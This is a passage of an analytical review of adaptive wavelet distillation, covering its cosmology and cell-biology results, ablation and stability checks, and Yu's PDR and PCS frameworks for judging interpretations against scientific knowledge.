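The learned wavelet responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop. This fits the biology, since a pit takes time to form and the cell removes the coat quickly. When Ha and colleagues started from Symlet 5 instead of DB5, the learned wavelets showed the same features at large values of γ.

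They also work through one prediction, for a trace that the model classifies as successful. The three largest contributions are each the product of a coefficient and its learned weight:

- 0.84 × 0.92 ≈ 0.77
- 0.65 × 0.84 ≈ 0.55
- 0.11 × 0.21 ≈ 0.02

The first two coefficients dominate. When Ha and colleagues drew the part of the signal corresponding to each coefficient, these two seemed to capture a gradual rise, a large peak and a steep fall at the end. The model adds up all 30 products and predicts success if the total exceeds a threshold. For traces it classifies as abortive, the coefficients are usually much smaller or negative. A biologist can check a prediction this way by hand, which isn't possible with the LSTM.

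AWD's accuracy is less impressive. It leaves about three-quarters of the variance in auxilin brightness unexplained, and raising R² from the LSTM's 0.237 to 0.262 reduces the typical error by less than 2%. The reported uncertainty of 0.001 for AWD covers only differences between training runs. With 1,005 test traces, the random choice of traces adds an uncertainty of roughly 0.02 to each model's R². The uncertainty in the difference between the models is probably smaller because they share the same test traces, but Ha and colleagues don't report it.

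A model with a low R² might still separate successful events from abortive ones well, because auxilin brightness can vary a lot among successful events and the model doesn't need to predict that variation to tell the two groups apart. Mammalian cells also have GAK, a close relative of auxilin that helps remove coats, so some successful events may show little auxilin. Ha and colleagues don't report how often the thresholded predictions are correct, which is probably the figure a biologist would want first. They also don't include a simple model based on an event's duration and peak brightness, although they mention that earlier researchers used such features.

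### What removing the interpretation loss tests

To test how much the neural network contributed, Ha and colleagues ran an ablation in which they removed the interpretation loss, so the wavelet adapted only to the signals. In cosmology, adapting to the signals alone reduced the error from DB5's 1.569 to 1.354, and adding the interpretation loss reduced it to 1.029. In cell biology, R² rose from 0.197 to 0.231 and then to 0.262. Adapting to the signals therefore gave about 40% of the improvement in cosmology and about half in cell biology, and the interpretation loss gave the rest. In both problems, the wavelet model outperformed the neural network only with the interpretation loss.

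This is good evidence that the interpretation loss helps, but not that the network is needed. During training, the filters get information about the outcome only through the network's gradients, so the ablation removes both that information and what the network learned. The full method also has two weights to tune against held-out predictions, λ and γ, while the ablated version has only λ.

The results lack a comparison with a wavelet trained directly on the outcomes. This would be easy to try in cell biology, where the whole model is small enough to train at once. It is harder with the peak counting used in cosmology, because small changes in a filter move peaks between bins abruptly. But a valid filter with ten entries has only four degrees of freedom, so researchers could search over those four numbers and keep the filter that predicts best on held-out maps. If this filter matched AWD,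 training the network would add computation without improving predictions. If AWD predicted better, that would be much stronger evidence that the network had learned something useful that is hard to get from the outcomes directly.

The compression results give little sign that the interpretation loss improved the cosmology predictions by making the explanation sparser. Ha and colleagues measured the share of coefficients whose size and attribution both exceeded 0.001. In cell biology, this share fell from 70.4% with DB5 to 57.4% with AWD. In cosmology, it fell only from 62.0% to 61.0%, although the prediction error fell by a third. However, this share isn't the same as the sum that AWD minimizes.

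### Stability checks

In the cell biology work, five training runs with different random seeds produced virtually identical wavelets, according to Yu's 2022 slides. The group also trained on random 80% subsamples of the data, and the average R² over ten seeds was 0.264, with an uncertainty of 0.01. This suggests that neither the wavelet nor its accuracy depends on a few unusual traces.

The slides don't indicate that the group retrained the LSTM for these checks, and its R² is still 0.237. A second LSTM with the same accuracy might have different gradients and lead to a different wavelet. The random split is also a limitation because traces from the same cell can end up in both the training and test sets. New cells, or images from another microscope, would be a harder test.

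The cosmology check is uninformative. Yu's slide describes an average over five seeds with 80% subsamples, but all six errors, including AWD's 1.029, match the original results to three decimal places. Averages over new subsamples would almost certainly differ a little, so the slide probably repeats the original numbers.

### Later work in both fields

Real lensing maps are noisy because galaxies' own shapes vary, and astronomers have to separate this variation from the distortion caused by matter. Ha and colleagues don't mention adding such noise to their maps. Ribli and colleagues found that their Laplace and Roberts cross filters were not robust to it, so they switched to a wider filter. With it, counting by steepness gave an error of 0.0148 for a simulated survey like those planned at the time, compared with 0.0196 for height. AWD could learn new filters from a network trained on noisy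 maps, but its lead on the published maps may not hold on noisy ones.

Dai and Seljak (2024), in *Multiscale Flow for Robust and Optimal Cosmological Analysis*, scored several methods on how tightly they jointly constrained Ω_m and the strength of matter clustering from noisy simulated maps, with higher scores meaning tighter constraints. At 30 galaxies per square arcminute, the power spectrum, which measures how much structure a map has at each scale, scored 52. Peak counts scored 85 and an image network 121. Their own method, which splits the map with a fixed Haar wavelet and uses neural networks to model the probability of the detail at each scale, scored 248. The best result came from combining wavelets with large networks rather than replacing the networks. Splitting the map by scale also helped them detect physical effects missing from the training simulations, a concern similar to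 the worry about simulation artifacts that motivated the AWD work. Simpler tools remain common, and IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, calls the power spectrum the workhorse of cosmology in an undated summary.

In cell biology, following individual pits is still the main way to tell successful events from abortive ones, according to the review *Growth-rate analysis of clathrin assembly* (Mondal and Kural, 2026). It covers a 2020 classifier that uses asymmetry in how the coat disassembles. This asymmetry seems related to the sharp drop in AWD's wavelet. The review doesn't cite AWD, and Ha and colleagues didn't compare their model with that classifier.

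Mondal and Kural stress that complete traces are hard to obtain. By one estimate they cite, accurate measurements require detection and tracking that are more than 99.9% correct, which experiments rarely achieve. They prefer to measure how fast clathrin brightness rises or falls over 12-second fragments and pool the results from many pits. Researchers have also trained a network to estimate maps of this activity from a single image. Neither approach can classify an individual event, so neither replaces AWD's model. However, that model needs complete traces and is exposed to the same tracking errors.

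## Yu's case for judging interpretations within a scientific field

Ha and colleagues judged the learned wavelets partly by whether they made sense to cosmologists and cell biologists. Yu had argued for this kind of test before AWD existed, and the AWD paper also supports it.

### Three criteria

*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, a 2019 paper by Murdoch, Singh, Yu and two others, defines the field's task as extracting relevant knowledge from a model, about either the data or what the model has learned. They call knowledge relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race, so judging an explanation requires knowing who will use it and for what.

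Their PDR framework has three criteria:

- **Predictive accuracy** is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. The test data should resemble the cases people care about, and a good average can hide large errors for one group.
- **Descriptive accuracy** is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned.
- **Relevancy** is whether the interpretation gives the intended audience insight into the problem.

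A new method counts as an improvement if it does better on at least one criterion without unduly harming the others.

A skin-cancer example from the review chapter by Singh and colleagues shows why the first two need separate tests. In a popular set of images, about half the benign lesions have a colorful patch next to them and none of the cancerous ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer. An interpretation that reveals this rule has high descriptive accuracy, even though the rule is medically absurd.

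### Checking interpretations against facts

In her 2022 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Yu went further than the PDR paper by arguing that researchers have to check interpretations against established knowledge, because "Scientific insights have to correspond to facts about the real world," as her slides read. She gave two grounds for trusting an interpretation of a network. Scientists in an established field can confirm it with their field's accumulated evidence, and the researchers can vet every step of the analysis that produced it.

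Singh and colleagues call such tests reality checks, the most common of which is predictive accuracy. Simulations with a known answer, like the test in which AWD had to recover DB5, are a weaker check and are useful only to the extent that they resemble reality. Researchers can also compare an interpretation with what a field already knows, or collect new data in a follow-up experiment. AWD has undergone all of these checks except a follow-up experiment.

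In the skin-cancer case, domain knowledge seems to have improved the model as well as helped check its results. Because the patches have nothing to do with cancer, the group retrained the network with a penalty for giving them importance. On test images without patches, the AUC (the chance that the network ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one) rose from 0.93 to 0.95. The F1 score, which combines missed cancers and false alarms, rose from 0.67 to 0.73. These figures are averages over only three runs.

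### Vetting the whole analysis

Yu's second ground for trust is the PCS framework, which she and her collaborators developed in response to the replication crisis of the early 2010s. Researchers at the companies Amgen and Bayer had found that they could replicate only 11–25% of major discoveries in preclinical cancer research, as *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science* (2025) recounts. Yu and Kumbier, in *Veridical data science* (2020), set out three principles:

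- Predictability means testing a model's predictions against data it has not seen.
- Computability means that the analysis is feasible with the available computing power.
- Stability means that the conclusion survives other reasonable choices the researchers could have made.

The principles apply at every step, from wording the question to interpreting the results, because people make judgment calls throughout. For example, two biologists might normalize the same measurements differently, and a finding that appears under only one normalization isn't very reliable.

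Yu and Kumbier give a procedure for measuring stability. Researchers choose a result of interest T, such as a list of selected features, and drop any model that predicts poorly. They then recompute T(D, A) for a range of altered datasets D and alternative algorithms A, and report how much it varies, for instance from its 10th to its 90th percentile. Researchers could pick alterations that make their result look stable. Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice is subjective and ask researchers to justify it in a public notebook, alongside the code, so that others can dispute it.

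By this standard, the checks on AWD are a start. The group varied the random seed and the training sample, but the learned wavelet could also depend on the teacher network, the attribution method and the way the software tracks clathrin traces. Murdoch and colleagues describe a more extensive check in an earlier project from Yu's group, which fitted 18 models to recordings of brain cells in macaques and searched for images that all 18 predicted would strongly activate a cell. Doing the same for AWD would mean training many teachers and distilling each one, so the computation needed for distillation limits how much stability testing is practical.

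### The argument in the AWD paper

Ha and colleagues write that their paper "deviates significantly from a typical NeurIPS paper". They complain that interpretability research has rapidly produced many methods with very little grounding in particular problems, which has left people confused about how to evaluate them. They therefore began with a question cosmologists had. They also hoped to move others beyond benchmarks such as MNIST, where the need for interpretability is "less cogent". MNIST has no audience whose understanding could improve, because nobody needs to learn how a computer tells a 3 from an 8.

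The approach clearly helped with the design of the final models. Knowledge of the two fields determined their form, such as counting peaks and ignoring when an event occurs within a clathrin trace. A generic classifier on top of the wavelet would probably have been harder to interpret.

The paper was designed around the criterion of relevancy, but the evidence that AWD meets it comes from people involved in the work. Singh and colleagues call relevancy "indisputable" when researchers use an interpretation directly to solve a problem in the field. That word is too strong for AWD, since the cosmology maps were simulated and the cell-biology model has not yet replaced auxilin tagging in experiments.

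The group had previously tested another interpretation method on people outside the project. They showed 11 subjects explanations of two networks, one with partly randomized weights, and asked which network was more accurate. On ImageNet photographs, subjects did better than chance only with the group's own method. In a similar test, biologists who hadn't worked on AWD could try to predict, from the learned wavelet alone, which traces the model would get wrong.

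### Does the wavelet describe the network?

Ha and colleagues say that AWD lets them "interpret a DNN [deep neural network] in terms of conventional wavelets". This is a claim about descriptive accuracy, but neither the NeurIPS paper nor the earlier preprint reports how closely the wavelet model agrees with the network.

The prediction scores can't fill the gap. In cell biology, R² was 0.262 for AWD and 0.237 for the LSTM. If each R² is the squared correlation between predictions and outcome, those correlations are ρ₁ ≈ 0.51 and ρ₂ ≈ 0.49. The correlation between the two models' predictions can then be anywhere in the range

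ρ₁ρ₂ ± √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)) ≈ 0.25 ± 0.75

or from about −0.5 to almost 1. A negative value is very unlikely, because both models learned from the same traces, but the published scores are compatible with quite weak agreement.

In cosmology, the two models have to agree fairly well. Their root-mean-square errors on the test maps were 0.0103 and 0.0116, so their predictions can differ by at most 0.022 on the same measure, while the true values range from 0.2023 to 0.4159. But they agree because both are close to the truth, so a network that relied heavily on dark voids and a model that only counted peaks could agree just as closely.

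Some indirect evidence supports AWD as a description of the network. In the synthetic test, the network predicted almost perfectly, so it must have learned something close to the true rule, and AWD found the wavelet behind that rule. Murdoch and colleagues recommend this design as a partial solution to the difficulty of measuring descriptive accuracy on real problems. However, the AWD researchers had used the known answer to choose the settings.

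Singh and colleagues report that contextual decomposition scores let experts confirm that the cell-biology LSTM used reasonable features, such as a trace's maximum value and its length. A large build-up of clathrin fits the maximum value. It's less clear that a build-up followed by a sharp drop captures the trace's length, although coefficients at the coarser scales could reflect it.

Three fairly cheap tests would say much more:

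- Correlate the errors of the wavelet model with those of the network. If both overestimate the same maps, they probably rely on similar information.
- Remove the parts of the signal that the wavelet model relies on, and measure how much the network's output changes compared with removing other parts of the same size.
- Distill a wavelet from an untrained network and compare it with the published one.

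The last test addresses a known problem with attributions. Murdoch and colleagues cite work showing that many popular methods give similar pictures for a trained network and a randomly initialized one, and that these pictures resemble an edge detector's output. Ha and colleagues found that the wavelets distilled from the LSTM also tended to be edge detectors over a reasonable range of settings. This may well be because clathrin traces have informative edges, and the better predictions with the interpretation loss suggest that the LSTM contributed something real. But an untrained network might also favor edge-like wavelets, and the test would show how much of the shape came from training.

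Yu's 2022 slides list "which DNNs are well distilled by AWD" as a question for future work. For now, the evidence that AWD finds good small models is much stronger than the evidence that those models explain the networks they came from. This matters little to a scientist who only wants to use the small model, since its workings can be inspected directly, but it matters much more to someone who plans to keep using the network and wants to know whether to trust it.

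### Does the standard reward confirmation?

If researchers accept an interpretation because it matches what a field believes, they may reject the most valuable discoveries. Both of AWD's findings, the importance of peaks in cosmology and the build-up and sharp drop of clathrin, matched what their fields expected.

In cosmology, some of the agreement also came from the selection method, because the researchers chose λ and γ by how well a peak-counting algorithm predicted. The chosen filters describe peaks well, but this is only modest evidence that the network relied on peaks. The maps rebuilt from high-scoring coefficients are better evidence, since they don't depend on counting peaks in the same way, and they also showed voids.

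When an interpretation contradicts accepted knowledge, the network may have learned something false, the interpretation may misdescribe the network, or the field may be wrong. Comparing the interpretation with accepted knowledge doesn't show which of these happened. In the skin-cancer case, it was easy to conclude that the network was at fault because everyone knows what a patch is. If AWD had produced a strange clathrin wavelet, it would have been hard to tell whether the biology, the LSTM or the distillation was wrong, because AWD's descriptive accuracy was unknown.

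Yu and Kumbier reasonably reply that recovering known phenomena is one reality check among several, and that predictable, stable results help them decide which experiments to run but don't replace those experiments. Their best example is iterative random forests, a method from Yu's group that searches for interactions between the molecules that regulate genes. Published physical experiments had already verified 80% of the pairwise interactions it found. That is a good reason to test the remaining 20% in the laboratory, though interactions between well-studied molecules are easier to confirm, so the share of new pairs that prove real could be lower.

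AWD hasn't reached that stage, and Yu listed new scientific insights from it as future work. The clathrin model does make testable predictions. For example, if a biologist slowed the removal of the coat, the final drop in brightness should become more gradual even when a vesicle forms, and the model should start to miss successful events. It would also help if the domain experts wrote down beforehand which wavelets they would consider implausible, because it is too easy to explain any shape after seeing it.

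### Interpretable from the start, or tested without experts

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should design interpretable models in the first place. In her view, explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

Yu's group agrees with much of this. Murdoch and colleagues prefer an interpretable model whenever it predicts well enough, and Singh and colleagues consider it ideal to use a simple model from the start. AWD also produces the kind of model Rudin wants, which people can use without trusting an explanation of the ResNet or the LSTM. Rudin and Yu's group disagree about how to build such a model, because AWD needs a black box during development. Until someone compares AWD with a wavelet trained directly on the outcomes, Rudin's position remains a viable alternative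 in both applications.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) pose a different challenge in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They agree with Yu that researchers have little consensus on what interpretability is or how to measure it, but they allow several levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, real users perform a real task. A less demanding level gives ordinary people a simplified task, and the least demanding uses a formal measure of quality as a proxy, with no people involved.

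Yu's argument is strongest against relying on proxies for relevancy, since a formula can't determine whether a cosmologist has learned anything. It is much weaker against proxies for descriptive accuracy, which Murdoch and colleagues define as how "objectively" an interpretation captures what the model learned. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) uses proxies to measure descriptive accuracy within the PDR framework. It splits the criterion into trueness and stability, so an interpretation has to be both right about the model and consistent. Yu's group could have used such measures to evaluate AWD without involving biologists, and working closely with domain experts was no reason to omit the measures.

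### Where there is no settled science

A general-purpose language model answers questions about law, cooking and programming, and no established field describes what should be going on inside it. Yu's standard still works for a narrow use, such as summarizing a hospital's medical records, where doctors are an obvious audience and medicine provides the facts for judging an interpretation. The standard is much harder to apply to a question such as how the model decides whether to follow an instruction.

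Later methods from Yu and her collaborators mostly handle this by checking explanations against the model's behavior. CD-T, from 2024, extends contextual decomposition to transformers to find circuits, which are small sets of components that perform a particular task. The researchers tested whether it recovered circuits that others had worked out by hand, and whether the circuit alone reproduced the full model's behavior. SPEX, from 2025, hides many different combinations of words in a prompt, records how the output changes, and fits a formula with a few interactions between words. ProxySPEX, also from 2025, first fits decision trees to those outputs and then extracts the interactions, which requires far fewer runs of the language model. A key test for both is how well the explanation predicts the model's output when other combinations of words are hidden.

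These tests measure descriptive accuracy, the criterion missing from AWD's evaluation. They provide less of what Yu asked for in 2022, because a circuit found by hand is itself an interpretation and a much weaker reference point than decades of cell biology. An explanation can also predict a model's output very well without helping anyone decide what to do about it.

In slides from September 2025, Yu (2025) continued to emphasize context, advocating an "in-context approach" to research in statistics and machine learning. She used "veridical" to mean both seeking truthful conclusions and being transparent about the process that led to them. With a general-purpose language model, transparency is the easier of the two to achieve. Researchers can't check a proposed circuit against a textbook, but they can report whether they find the same circuit after rewording the prompts, retraining the model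 or switching to another method.
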